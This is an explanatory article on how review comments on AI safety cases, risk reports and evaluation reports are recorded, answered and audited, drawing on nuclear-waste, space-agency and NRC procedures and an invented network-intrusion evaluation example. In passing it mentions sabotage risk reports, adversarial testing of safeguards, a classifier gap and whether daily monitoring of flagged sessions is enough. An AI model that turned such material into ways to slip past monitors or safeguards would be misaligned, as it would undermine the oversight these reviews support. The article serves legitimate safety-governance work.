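# Recording and auditing review comments on AI safety cases and evaluation reports

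## What is reviewed in AI safety reports, and what a review record is for

Developers of advanced AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, write reports on what their models can do, what harm could result, and why they consider the risk acceptable. Colleagues, outside experts and sometimes officials read these reports and raise objections, for example that a test was too easy or that a conclusion goes beyond the data. A *review record* keeps these comments, the authors' responses, the decision on each comment, the signatures, and the versions of the document that the reviewers read, so that someone who was not present can check what happened.

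Engineering programmes, especially in nuclear waste disposal, have long kept review records, but AI developers are only beginning to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, describes outside review of the company's risk reports as an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

### The documents

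In a *safety case*, the people responsible for a system set out their reasons and evidence for believing that it is safe enough to use for a particular purpose. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators had mostly checked compliance with rules, but now they set a goal and left the operator to argue that its plant met it, on the theory that the operator knew the plant best. The offshore oil and rail industries adopted safety cases after their own disasters in the late 1980s.

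*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to AI and divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough". In the paper's example, a system fails if its chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more per year. The arguments connect the evidence to the objectives, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as who has access to the model and which safeguards are running. The developer's staff write the case before a go/no-go decision, typically whether to deploy. Someone else reviews it before it goes to the decision-maker, for example the board of directors. Everyone starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them that it is safe.

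An *evaluation report* is more limited than a safety case. It describes tests of an AI system and their results. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, it is one piece of evidence in the safety case, alongside others such as a report from outside testers who tried to make the model misbehave. The best-known kind is the *system card*, which a developer's own staff write and publish when they release a model, so it bears on the decision to release that one model.

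A *risk report* is a document in which a developer argues how large a given risk from its models is. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months. Each report has a coverage date at most 30 days before publication. It covers every model that Anthropic has publicly deployed by that date, plus some that it uses only internally. The company's subject-matter experts draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve it and decide what to do about development and deployment as a result. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long.

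In practice these types overlap, and Anthropic notes that risk reports share much of their content with system cards. A reviewer of an evaluation report can object to its tests and numbers. A safety case or risk report also contains an argument that the numbers show the system is safe enough, and a reviewer can reject that argument while accepting every number.

### The reviewers

Some reviewers work for the developer but did not help write the report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) lists two employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, on its title page under "Internal Review", separately from the authors. Anthropic published this trial risk report in October 2025 and released their review alongside it. Internal reviewers know the systems and can ask a colleague for the raw data, but readers have to weigh the fact that these reviewers and the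 authors have the same employer.

An outside body with confidential access is further removed from the developer. The main example so far is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that has reviewed unredacted copies of several Anthropic reports. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, donations fund METR and it takes no payment for its work, though AI companies have given it model access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of a model. Anthropic's policy bars it from choosing a reviewing organisation that has a financial interest in the company. Readers of such a review cannot see everything the reviewer saw. In November 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" from a later METR study and that this made METR's work harder for others to check,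 in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Other reviewers are outsiders who have only the published text. They have no obligations to the developer and can write what they like, but they have to trust the developer's account of the facts. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomes risk reports but adds that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

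A regulator differs from other kinds of reviewer because it can refuse approval. Buhl, Sett and colleagues describe how regulators in nuclear power and offshore petrochemicals must approve a safety case before granting a licence, so the same body reviews and decides. They discuss this as an option for governments regulating frontier AI. For now, the company usually makes the decision itself. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, which Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote for the UK's AI Security Institute, presents the process as a loop. A writer sends the case to a red team (people whose job is to attack it), which either returns it with feedback or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also return it. Each return leads to another draft, and someone has to keep track of why the case was returned.

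### One comment, from objection to changed sentence

In this invented example, draft 3 of an evaluation report contains the sentence "The model solved 2 of 40 network-intrusion tasks, so it cannot break into a network without expert help." A reviewer finds in the test logs that 11 of the 38 failed runs ended because the model ran out of time while still working. She writes that these runs do not show that the model was unable to solve the tasks, and asks the authors to repeat them with more time or to weaken the claim. Her note is a *review comment*, which is a reviewer's written objection, question or request about an identified passage or claim. She marks it *mandatory*, which means nobody may approve the document until the comment is resolved.

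The authors repeat the 11 runs with four times the time limit. The model solves three more tasks, fails six outright and runs out of time again on two. They enter these results as their response, along with a *disposition*, the recorded decision on a comment. Here it is "accepted"; it could also have been "rejected", with reasons, or "withdrawn" if the reviewer had dropped the point. In draft 4 they remove the claim about expert help and change the sentence to "The model solved 5 of 40 network-intrusion tasks, and two further runs ended unfinished, so the true figure may be higher."

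The reviewer now does a *re-review*, another review of a document after its authors have changed it. She finds that the sentence is fine, but the summary on the first page still gives 2 of 40. The authors correct it in draft 5, and she signs. Her signature marks *closure*, the point at which the reviewer, or an authority deciding a dispute, accepts the disposition. If the authors had treated the comment as finished when they typed "accepted", the wrong number would have stayed in the summary, the part of the report that most people read.

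The review record includes all of these documents, from the marked-up draft 3 to the signature. An *audit trail* also requires the records to be linked and dated, so that an outsider can reconstruct who raised what, what the authors answered and what changed. A folder of comments is a review record of sorts, but it isn't an audit trail if the comments give page numbers and nobody noted which draft the pages belong to.

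### Checking the model, the document and the review

People use "review" for three activities that need different evidence, and a good result in one tells little about the others.

Checking the model means running it. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several ways to do this, including replication testing, which repeats the developer's own tests, and adversarial testing, which tries to get around the safeguards as an attacker would. Replication may require a near-identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, and the Forum admits that this is often hard to arrange. In the invented case, an outsider checking the model would rerun the 40 tasks.

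To check the document, a reviewer reads it along with whatever supporting material the developer provides. The reviewer can ask whether a test measures what its designers say it measures, such as whether a hacking exercise requires real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving, and whether the conclusion follows from the results. Neither question requires access to the model, but this is also the method's weakness. The Frontier Model Forum points out that documentation describes intended designs, which may differ from what is actually running, and that such a review holds for only one moment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on that report, highlights the company's disclosure of an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in its classifiers, the programs that screen what users ask of a model and what it produces. Someone who reviewed only a description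 of the classifiers would have been unlikely to find the gap.

An auditor checks that the review took place as claimed, including whether the comment existed before the approval date, whether the person who signed had the authority to sign, and whether the corrected sentence is in the published version. Anthropic's policy provides for something close to this. About once a year, the company will commission a third party to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such an auditor can find every signature in place on a report whose conclusion is wrong. Habli and colleagues warn that safety cases can degenerate into a bureaucratic paper exercise, a danger exposed by the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006. Review records are, if anything, more prone to this, since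 filling in a form is easier than making an argument. But without a record, the auditor has nothing to check, and readers have only the company's word that experts reviewed the report.

### What a published report leaves out

A good record shows what reviewers objected to, what changed as a result, and what was still in dispute when someone approved the document. Readers can't learn any of this from the published final report alone. In the invented case, a reader of draft 5 sees 5 of 40 but can't tell that the authors once wrote 2 of 40 and drew a stronger conclusion from it. If the text mentions no disagreement, there may have been none, the authors may have overruled the reviewers, or nobody may have read the draft closely.

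Readers have the same problem with tests. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in late 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the system card did not mention any pre-release safety testing. Outsiders could not tell whether DeepSeek had skipped the tests or had run them without publishing the results.

Keeping a better record takes little effort. Anthropic (2026) publishes past versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, some with a redline, a copy that marks the changes. After version 3.0 came out in February 2026, readers noted two unclear points, one of them about the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The wording about squeezing two years of progress into one could have meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or only doubling the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic clarified that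 it meant the rate of improvement, and it explained the change on its website. Anyone can therefore see both the objection and the revised text. The page does not identify the readers or show whether they raised other points that Anthropic rejected, which is the information a company has the least reason to volunteer.

The policy goes somewhat further for risk reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the internal feedback with the draft, and the board and the Trust receive it afterwards. But the procedure does not require a written answer to each comment; Anthropic says only that it "may" use the feedback to improve the report. Outside reviewers get the report within a week of its going to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for their public commentary within 30 days. Their objections can therefore arrive after the executives have approved the report,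 too late to be mandatory in any useful sense. Anthropic says it will try to work toward having the outside review finished before the board and the Trust look at the report, and that it may later require this.

### Document versions and model versions

A document and the model it describes have separate version histories, and either can change without the other. In early 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, dated 11 February and 3 March. The text had changed, but both versions covered the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's broader risk report, dated February 2026, no longer covered all the company's models once it had built a newer one, Claude Mythos Preview, even though the report had not been edited. In a footnote to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR warns that the claims in the report and the review cover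 only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and so do not apply to Mythos Preview.

Authors can try to plan for this. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's argument that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also hold for future models within a specified scope. Buhl, Sett and colleagues include a margin in their sketch for a year's expected gains from better prompting and tooling, and for some further training. Once a system exceeds that margin, the developer must write a new safety case. A reviewer can object to the claim that a given model still falls within such a scope, as with any other claim.

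A model's name does not fully identify the system that the testers assessed. The same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) behave differently with a different system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools or safeguards, and a changed scoring script can change a result even when the model stays the same. A *configuration* is the exact system assessed, including the version of each of these parts. The reviewer's comment about the 11 unfinished runs therefore needs to refer to both draft 3 of the report and the configuration that produced the logs. If the company switches to a newer model before draft 5, the corrected sentence will still match the comment, but the result of 5 of 40 will describe a system that the company no longer uses.

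## How engineering programmes record, answer and close a review comment

The comment about the 11 unfinished runs was easy to close because the authors agreed with it. Organisations also need rules for harder cases, in which an author thinks the reviewer is wrong or a reviewer refuses to sign. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Document Review* (1993) set out such rules for the US civilian radioactive waste programme, which was responsible for preparing an underground repository for spent fuel from power stations. Revision 1 of this 15-page procedure, QAP 6.2, took effect in July 1993. It set minimum requirements, and local offices could add their own steps.

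The procedure uses two forms. The Document Review Record is a cover form that lists the review criteria and has signature blocks. The Comment Sheet lists each comment and its response, with a box beside the response where the reviewer can accept it.

A *review coordinator* runs the process and answers the comments. The coordinator is the director responsible for developing the document if the programme's own staff write it, or whoever has the task of accepting it for the programme if another organisation submits it. The coordinator therefore usually wants the document finished, which makes the role less neutral than its title suggests.

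### Choosing the reviewers and the criteria

The coordinator first decides who has to read the document. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's rules, every organisation or discipline that a new document affects must review it, and the coordinator adds others until the reviewers together cover all the expertise in it. Reviewers need documented training and experience, and the coordinator must send them any background material they can't easily get themselves.

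Reviewers also have to be independent, in a fairly narrow sense. They "shall not review any portion of a document that they directly participated in developing", or that they were responsible for preparing. The author of chapter 2 may review chapter 5, as long as someone independent reads each section. An author's close colleagues may also review the author's work. The two employees who reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report would therefore satisfy the rule, provided they had not worked on the parts they read.

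The coordinator then writes down which criteria each reviewer should apply. The procedure has a standard list in three groups (management, technical and quality assurance), and the coordinator can add criteria for a particular document. The technical criteria include whether the assumptions are explicit and reasonable, and whether a qualified person could follow the calculations. One organisation might check technical adequacy while another checks only compliance with quality assurance requirements. When returning the form, each reviewer signs a statement that they have read, understood and used the assigned criteria.

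The criteria assigned to each reviewer determine how much a later reader can infer from a clean form. If the only criteria on a reviewer's form concern format, her signature is not evidence that she checked the analysis. In the invented example, without a written assignment, each reviewer could have assumed that another was checking whether the logs supported the conclusion.

### What makes a comment mandatory

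QAP 6.2 defines a mandatory comment as one that must be resolved and that identifies and describes at least one of three defects in the document under review: a conflict with an existing programme requirement, a failure to meet a stated review criterion, or inadequacies or errors that could make the document less suitable "for its intended purpose". The U.S. Department of Energy's reviewers mark mandatory comments with an asterisk and all others with an "n".

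The comment about the unfinished runs would qualify on the third ground, because claiming that the model can't break into a network, when nobody has shown this, could lead to the wrong decision about its release. A comment that says only that the reviewer isn't convinced would not meet the requirement that it "identifies and describes" a problem, because it gives the authors nothing to resolve.

Only designated reviewers can make mandatory comments. Anyone else may send comments, but the coordinator treats them as non-mandatory whatever they contain. If an engineer who was not a designated reviewer had noticed the 11 runs, nobody would have had to resolve her comment. Her best option would probably have been to persuade a designated reviewer to adopt it.

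Reviewers sometimes use the asterisk too freely, so the coordinator may change a comment that a reviewer has wrongly marked as mandatory. The coordinator has to write a justification in the response block, and the reviewer has to accept it. If the reviewer's acceptance weren't required, the director in charge of a document could turn every serious objection into a suggestion. Suppose the reviewer had also demanded, with an asterisk, that the authors test the model on phishing emails. The coordinator could write that the report makes no claim about phishing and that another report covers it. If the reviewer accepted this, the sheet would show the original asterisk, the reason for the change and her agreement.

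### Response, acceptance and concurrence

Once the reviewers return their comment sheets, the coordinator writes the responses and makes sure that someone changes the document to match them. The reviewers then get the modified document and copies of all the review records and comment sheets, so they can check the responses against the new text and, apparently, see what the other reviewers objected to.

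Each reviewer now makes two decisions, which the U.S. Department of Energy records in separate blocks. For each of her own mandatory comments, she initials and dates the "accept" block if the response satisfies her, and leaves it blank if it doesn't. She then signs the "concurrence" block if she finds the updated document as a whole suitable for its purpose. If she won't sign, she has to write down the mandatory comment her refusal is based on.

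The two decisions can differ. In the invented case, the reviewer could have initialled the response about the 11 runs because the sentence was now right, and still withheld concurrence because the first page gave the old figure. If the form had only a single box for "resolved", she would have had to misreport one of those decisions.

If a reviewer leaves a concurrence block unsigned, the coordinator first tries to negotiate a response the reviewer can accept. If that fails, the coordinator takes the dispute to progressively higher levels of management until someone settles it. The document can't go forward until every mandatory comment is resolved and every concurrence block is signed. If a settlement involves more than minor editorial changes, the affected reviewers have to concur again.

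It is unclear what happens if a senior manager rules against a reviewer and she still won't sign. Read literally, the procedure gives her a veto, because the coordinator needs every signature. The programme can't have quite intended that, since there would then be little point in taking disputes to a manager. The independence rule also covers reviewers but not the managers who decide disputes, and those managers may be responsible for the schedule. An AI developer that copied this procedure would send disputes to the executives who decide on release, though it would at least have a record of the reviewer's objection and of who ruled on it.

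### The form at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant is a working repository, deep in a salt formation in New Mexico, for waste from the US nuclear weapons programme. Its field office in Carlsbad had its own procedure, MP 4.2, and revision 4 of it is the U.S. Department of Energy's *Document Review* (2005). The *preparer*, who drafts the document, also coordinates the review, answers the comments and assembles the records. The preparer proposes the reviewers in a table, which the office manager or another approving official has to approve or modify before the document goes out. (A senior member of staff may approve the table for his or her own document, which rather weakens the safeguard.)

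Every document gets a management review, a technical review and a quality assurance review, and certain important ones also get a legal review. Technical and quality assurance reviewers must be independent of the original work. They record their comments on a form with the fields below. The right-hand column shows how the invented comment might look after the authors' first response.

| Field | Filled in by | Entry in the invented example |
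|---|---|---|
| Document title | Preparer | Network-intrusion evaluation report |
| Document number and revision | Preparer | Report 7, draft 3 |
| Assigned reviewer | Preparer | The reviewer's name |
| Comments due by | Preparer | 16 March |
| Page | Reviewer | 12 |
| Paragraph or section | Reviewer | 4.1 |
| Comment | Reviewer | In 11 of the 38 failed runs the model ran out of time while still working. Repeat them with more time or weaken the claim. |
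| Response | Preparer | Agree. We repeated the 11 runs with four times the limit. The sentence now gives 5 of 40. |
| REJ (reject) | Reviewer | Marked, because the summary still gives 2 of 40 |
| Signature and date, under "Comment Resolution Approved" | Reviewer | Empty until the authors correct the summary |

The revision number is in the heading, so a page number in the first column always belongs to a known draft.

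An empty reject column on the 2005 form means that the reviewer has no complaint, and one signature at the end accepts all the responses together, so a reviewer who overlooks a row closes that comment by accident. On the 1993 sheet in QAP 6.2, an empty accept block means that the comment is still open, so an overlooked comment stays open. The 1993 sheet takes more initials, but it seems better for a record that strangers will have to rely on.

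The U.S. Department of Energy's MP 4.2 requires the preparer to resolve every comment that arrives by the deadline, with no separate class of mandatory comments. The preparer must clearly indicate agreement or disagreement with each comment and justify any disagreement, even on a small point. If the reviewer still objects, the two people's supervisors decide, and if the supervisors can't agree, the office manager does. That is the rule in the section on resolving comments, but elsewhere the 13-page document gives the decision to the deputy manager, the assistant manager or the office directors, and the instructions for the form give it to "the appropriate approving authority". The parties to a real dispute might therefore have had to settle first who should decide it.

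Reviewers should get at least ten working days from when the preparer sends the document out. Anyone who needs longer has to ask in writing, and a preparer who refuses has to give a justification. The preparer may also set a shorter period, but the request must then clearly state the due date and note that it allows fewer than ten days, which leaves a record that the review was shortened.

A reviewer with no comments must still sign a form with "No comments" in the comment block, and the preparer must keep it. The signed form doesn't prove that the reviewer read the document carefully, but it records who claims to have read it.

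Before asking for approval, the preparer has to check that all the forms have signatures and put together a records package. The package consists of:

- the approved table of reviewers
- the draft as the preparer sent it out for review
- the review forms
- any requests for more time
- any refusals of those requests
- the final document, with its signature page if it has one
- the notice of electronic posting, if there is one
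- any interim change notices

An outsider with this package can compare the text before and after the review and look up the reason for a change. But the list doesn't include intermediate drafts. In the invented case, the package would contain drafts 3 and 5 but not draft 4, in which the summary was still wrong, so the only record of that mistake would be the mark in the reject column.

Outside organisations have a weaker position. They receive the document after the authors have dealt with the internal reviewers' comments. The preparer and the approving official then decide how to incorporate the outside comments. Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports are in much the same position.

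A lighter procedure from the same field deals with the overruled reviewer more clearly. Nye County, Nevada, which contains Yucca Mountain, the proposed site of the civilian repository, ran its own scientific programme. Under the Nye County Nuclear Waste Repository Project Office's *Independent Technical Review* (2008), reviewers preferably edit the document with tracked changes and, where they can, suggest a solution to each problem. The lead author answers every edit and comment. If the lead author and a reviewer can't agree, the project's geoscience manager decides and records the decision in an attachment to a second form, used for this purpose. The reviewers then sign a line saying that the authors have revised the document as the manager recommended, which a reviewer who still thinks the manager was wrong can sign honestly. Apart from the form, the marked-up file is the whole record,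 which keeps the burden small.

The geoscience manager can also send a problem to outside experts when internal review can't settle it. The office's examples include crucial interpretations under significant uncertainty and tests that have no standard industry procedure yet. Much of AI safety testing fits that description. Experts who dissent have to state their reasons in the relevant sections of the panel's report.

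### Review item discrepancies in space projects

Space agencies hold reviews at set points in a project to assess its technical state, using a package of documents that the project delivers. The European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations agree on common standards through ECSS. Under one of these, *Organization and conduct of reviews* (2008), reviewers record problems as *review item discrepancies*, which are issues "not compliant with a requirement, a review objective or a design goal". In practice, reviewers also use the form for questions. NASA uses the same term, and its *Technical Reviews and Review Item Discrepancy (RID) Processing, MSFC Programs and Projects* (2009) sets requirements for the Marshall Space Flight Center.

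An ECSS review involves more parties than a document review. In ECSS terms, the *consumer* specifies and pays for the project, the *customer* makes sure the work gets done, and the *supplier* does it. The consumer appoints a review authority, also known as the board, which appoints a review team.

A member of the team fills in the first sheet of the form with the document, page and paragraph, the discrepancy and a recommended solution, and signs it. The panel chair then marks the item as accepted, rejected or withdrawn, and as major or minor. An item is major if it affects an objective of the review and minor if the project can deal with it as part of normal work. The team and the customer then agree which issues to resolve with the supplier, who writes a position on the second sheet. At a joint meeting, the team, customer and supplier try to agree on a disposition, set actions with due dates,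 and list the disagreements for the board to settle.

Under the ECSS rules, an item closes when "all parties" have agreed on the disposition and any actions that go with it. Anything still open goes to the board for a final decision. It is unclear whether the person who raised the item counts as a party. On the example form, the originator signs the first sheet, but the disposition and close-out blocks on the second sheet have lines only for the consumer and the supplier. The standard does require someone to tell the originator when a resulting action closes. An engineer who found a flaw might therefore learn afterwards that others had settled it, whereas under QAP 6.2 the coordinator would have needed her initials. On the other hand, the ECSS rules make it harder for one reviewer to delay a project by refusing to agree.

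"Closed" also has a different meaning in ECSS. The nuclear waste reviewers check the changed document before they accept a response, but the ECSS definition requires only agreement on what to do, and the customer follows up the actions separately. Under this definition, the comment about the unfinished runs could close as soon as everyone had agreed to repeat them. Someone who read only a list of closed items could easily assume that the work was done. The example form has a further block for close-out references and a closing date, where a careful team can record that it is.

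### Requests for additional information

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews applications to build, operate or modify reactors. Its staff can't edit an application, so when something is missing or unclear they send the applicant a formal request for additional information. The NRC's *Processing Requests for Additional Information* (2021) divides such a request into three parts: the regulation at stake, the technical problem and where it occurs in the application, and the information the applicant should supply.

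In the model example given to the staff, a reactor operator leaves 11 radioactive isotopes out of its estimate of what would be in the air where workers handle spent fuel, because it doesn't expect them to be there. The plant's current safety report treats them as present in very low quantities. In the request, the reviewer cites the radiation exposure rules, says it is unclear why some of the isotopes would be absent, and explains that high concentrations could increase workers' doses or complicate refuelling. The reviewer then asks how the operator reached its assumption. An outsider can see what is wrong and why it matters, which is less often true of a comment like "please justify".

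Before sending a request, the reviewer is expected to draft the NRC's own safety evaluation, leaving "holes" where evidence is missing, and each request should fill one of them. If no sentence in the draft depends on the answer to a question, the question probably isn't needed. The reviewer's branch chief approves the request, and a project manager sends a draft to the applicant and offers a telephone call to clear up misunderstandings. The applicant may not try out answers on a private call, because the technical substance has to be discussed in public. The applicant usually has 30 days to reply in writing, and the NRC may deny the application if the applicant misses the deadline.

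The NRC alone decides when a question is closed, and its process has no step at which the applicant agrees that the question is settled. The technical reviewer evaluates the reply and works it into the draft evaluation. If the reply isn't good enough, the reviewer can ask again, but only with division management's agreement. The final requests are public records, but the finished safety evaluation doesn't have to cite the questions or the replies, so readers may have to trace for themselves what became of a particular question.

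An outside reviewer of an AI risk report can copy the three-part question and the draft with holes, but can't meaningfully copy the NRC's 30-day deadline, which depends on the agency's power to refuse a licence.

### Trivial comments and slow reviews

People who have worked with forms like these often complain that they encourage trivial comments and slow the work. A reviewer has to return a form, and listing missing commas is the easiest way to show that they read the document. The author then has to answer each item. The one comment that matters might have taken the reviewer a week to work out, but it gets a single row like all the others.

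Dividing comments into mandatory and non-mandatory removes much of the work of answering them. Under QAP 6.2, the coordinator must consider every comment but answers the non-mandatory ones only "as time permits", and the reviewer has no right to accept or refuse those answers. A long list of missing commas therefore can't delay the document. MP 4.2 doesn't make this division, so every comment that arrives on time needs a resolution. However, a technical editor reads the text after the other reviewers have finished, which gives them less reason to look for punctuation errors.

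The filter can still let minor comments through, however, because failure to meet a stated criterion is enough to make a comment mandatory. The U.S. Department of Energy's standard criteria for management reviewers include whether the document is user friendly and whether a more logical order is possible. A reviewer with the second criterion could mark a complaint about chapter order as mandatory with an asterisk, and the coordinator could downgrade it only with the reviewer's consent. The remedy is to choose the criteria more carefully at the start. The procedure includes similar advice for supplier documents, for which coordinators should select only criteria that apply and not, for example, the programme's own formatting rules.

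Under QAP 6.2, a coordinator considers late comments "if possible" and returns the rest to the reviewer, who can then request a change by some other route. The deadline protects the schedule, and the reviewer at least learns that nobody dealt with the point. In Carlsbad, if the reviewer didn't ask for an extension, the preparer decides whether a late comment is significant or relevant and whether to incorporate it. The U.S. Department of Energy requires a written reason for refusing an extension but not for dismissing a late comment. It is hard to defend letting the person who wrote the document dismiss a comment without giving a reason. If the reviewer in the invented example had needed another day to get through the logs, the authors could have ignored her comment without explanation. A better rule would keep the deadline but require the record to state what each late comment was and why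 nobody acted on it.

Neither of the two waste procedures includes figures on how long reviews took, but the regulator provides some evidence. An internal NRC audit (2017) examined 32 requests for additional information from April to December 2016, when the reactor office typically issued 25 a month. Few needed a second round, and those that did usually followed an inadequate reply. Most operators answered within 30 days. NRC staff took an average of nine days to issue a request after the clarifying call, which missed the target of five but improved on the earlier average of 20.

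The auditors reported that most of the requests were relevant, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the requests weren't trivial. The auditors disagreed about what relevance meant, lacked the resources to investigate individual cases thoroughly, and were judging requests from their own divisions, though not ones they had written themselves. Some staff objected to the compulsory draft with holes, but most of the auditors defended it because it imposed discipline on the review.

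The NRC's later guidance is meant to stop trivial questions before staff send them. Staff have to explain the significance of their questions and may leave a low-risk point alone if the application already addresses the requirement. In one example, an operator wants longer intervals between leak tests of a reactor's containment and relies on a method the NRC has already approved. The operator mentions in passing that emergency equipment added after the Fukushima accident lowers the risk further. The guidance suggests that it may not be worth asking by how much, because the approved analysis already shows a very low risk and the answer wouldn't change the decision.

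The pressure for speed has since increased. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale and to set fixed deadlines of no more than 12 or 18 months for licensing decisions, so these rules may change as well. In a later memo, the NRC told staff to gather information with whichever tool is most efficient, listing audits and short confirmations alongside full requests, but anything needed to support a safety finding must still go into the official file. According to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026), fixed caps on applicants' fees for such reviews came into force on 1 October 2026. Once a review reaches its cap, the agency presumably has to pay for any further questions itself.

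## How a revised document is reviewed again

The reviewer in the invented example signed draft 5 because the sentence about network intrusion and the summary both gave 5 of 40. Suppose that section 6, which she wasn't assigned, contains the sentence "The model fails at 95% of intrusion tasks, so a daily check of flagged sessions is enough." A second reviewer, who knows about monitoring, accepted that sentence in draft 3, when it matched the result of 2 of 40. The corrected result means that the model fails at no more than 87.5% of the tasks, and a daily check may be too slow. Nobody has edited section 6, and the second reviewer's initials are still on the form beside a claim that is no longer correct.

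A revision that settles one comment can invalidate a passage that another reviewer has already accepted. The author may not notice, because they are focused on the comment they are addressing. Someone therefore has to decide who reviews the document again and how much of it they read.

### Who has to look at the change

The civilian waste programme's procedure, QAP 6.2, has rules for changes at three stages. While the coordinator is still settling comments, the affected reviewers must concur again if a change goes beyond an editorial correction. Even a one-character change, such as replacing a 2 with a 5, isn't editorial if it changes a result.

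Some documents then go to a change control board for approval, and its members may also have comments. The U.S. Department of Energy requires the coordinator to evaluate these comments in writing and to incorporate every one that affects the technical content. The disciplines or organisations affected by the changes then review them, following the same steps as in the first review. Without this second review, the board could change a technical passage after the experts had signed.

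In the third stage, after the programme has issued the document, only the organisations or disciplines affected by a change have to review it. The exception is the quality assurance office, which reviews every change if it reviewed the previous version. The procedure gives no reason for this, but quality requirements tend to be scattered through a document, and an author simplifying a process can easily cut a record-keeping step by mistake.

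These rules work only if the coordinator correctly identifies who is affected. In the invented case, he would have to realise that a comment about time limits matters to the person who checks monitoring. He also has little incentive to look for more reviewers.

At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, by contrast, the U.S. Department of Energy follows MP 4.2 and sends revised documents back to the original review team unless someone specifically designates other organisations. Under this rule, the monitoring reviewer would get draft 5 without anyone having to work out why he needs it. The drawback is that some people will read revisions that don't concern them.

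A revision can also undo an earlier correction. A new author who joins for draft 6 might restore the mistaken claim "it cannot break into a network" because the sentence is clearer, and the reviewer who caught the mistake may have left. When the U.S. Department of Energy revised QAP 6.2 in 1993, it added a standard criterion requiring management reviewers to ask whether anyone had checked the document's change history, so that a new change wouldn't conflict with a requirement from an earlier one. The form requesting the revision links the addition to a corrective action, so the programme had probably run into this problem.

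### The crosswalk

A reviewer who gets a revised document has to check how her comments were handled. If the authors have moved sections around, the page number on her form won't lead her to the right text. MP 4.2 allows the preparer to add a cross-reference in the response column to the new text that addresses the comment. Staff sometimes call this cross-reference a *crosswalk*. It is optional, and the U.S. Department of Energy intends it for revisions so extensive that a reviewer would struggle to tell whether the authors had resolved her comment.

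Suppose the reviewers made three comments on draft 3 of the invented report. A crosswalk to draft 5 might look like the table below. The last column is an addition to the Carlsbad version, which records only where the authors dealt with each comment.

| Comment on draft 3 | Response | Where to look in draft 5 | Other passages that relied on the old text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Section 4.1: 11 failed runs ended because the model ran out of time. | Accepted. We repeated the runs. | Section 4.1 and the summary | Section 6, which uses the old failure rate |
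| 2. Section 4.3: the text doesn't list the tools the model could use. | Accepted. We added a list. | Appendix B (section 4.3 now covers scoring) | None found |
| 3. Section 5.2: the comparison uses one human analyst, who had twice as much time as the model. | Accepted. We deleted the comparison. | Nowhere. In draft 3 it was the second paragraph of section 5.2. | Section 7, which calls the model "weaker than a junior analyst" |

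Without the crosswalk, the reviewer who made comment 2 would open section 4.3, find a description of the scoring, and conclude that the authors had ignored her.

Comment 3 needs more care because the authors settled it by deleting the disputed comparison. Deletion is often the quickest way to settle a comment, and sometimes the right one, but it leaves nothing in the new text to point to. The entry therefore has to give the old location, and an outsider needs draft 3 to see what the authors removed. The conclusion in section 7 also still depends on the deleted comparison. The reviewer may have wanted a fair comparison rather than none, in which case "accepted" is misleading. She should see the deletion and say whether it satisfies her.

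The entry for comment 1 leads the coordinator to section 6, and so to the monitoring reviewer. But the last column's reliability depends on how thoroughly the author searched, because "None found" could mean that he checked every chapter or that he looked for half a minute.

### Major, interim and minor changes

Requiring the whole review team to check every typo correction would discourage authors from fixing typos. The Carlsbad Field Office (CBFO) addresses this in a companion procedure, MP 4.4, which divides changes into three classes.

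*Minor changes* include spelling and grammar corrections that don't change the meaning, renumbered sections, new organisational titles without new responsibilities, and clarifications that don't affect the document's intent. CBFO defines an *interim change* as a small change to a document or process that doesn't affect the document's intent. The two definitions overlap so much that an author could put many changes in either class. Unlike a minor change, an interim change must go through the table of reviewers and the comment form from MP 4.2, so it leaves a review record. A *major change* is any change that fits neither definition.

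The organisations that reviewed and approved the original must also review and approve a major change, unless the table of reviewers designates others. For interim and minor changes, CBFO requires at least three people: someone technical, the quality assurance manager or a designee, and someone with the same level of authority as the original approver. If CBFO delegates this authority to a lower level, a letter recording the delegation goes into the records package. Because even a spelling correction goes through these people, an author can't get a substantive change through by calling it minor unless all of them miss it.

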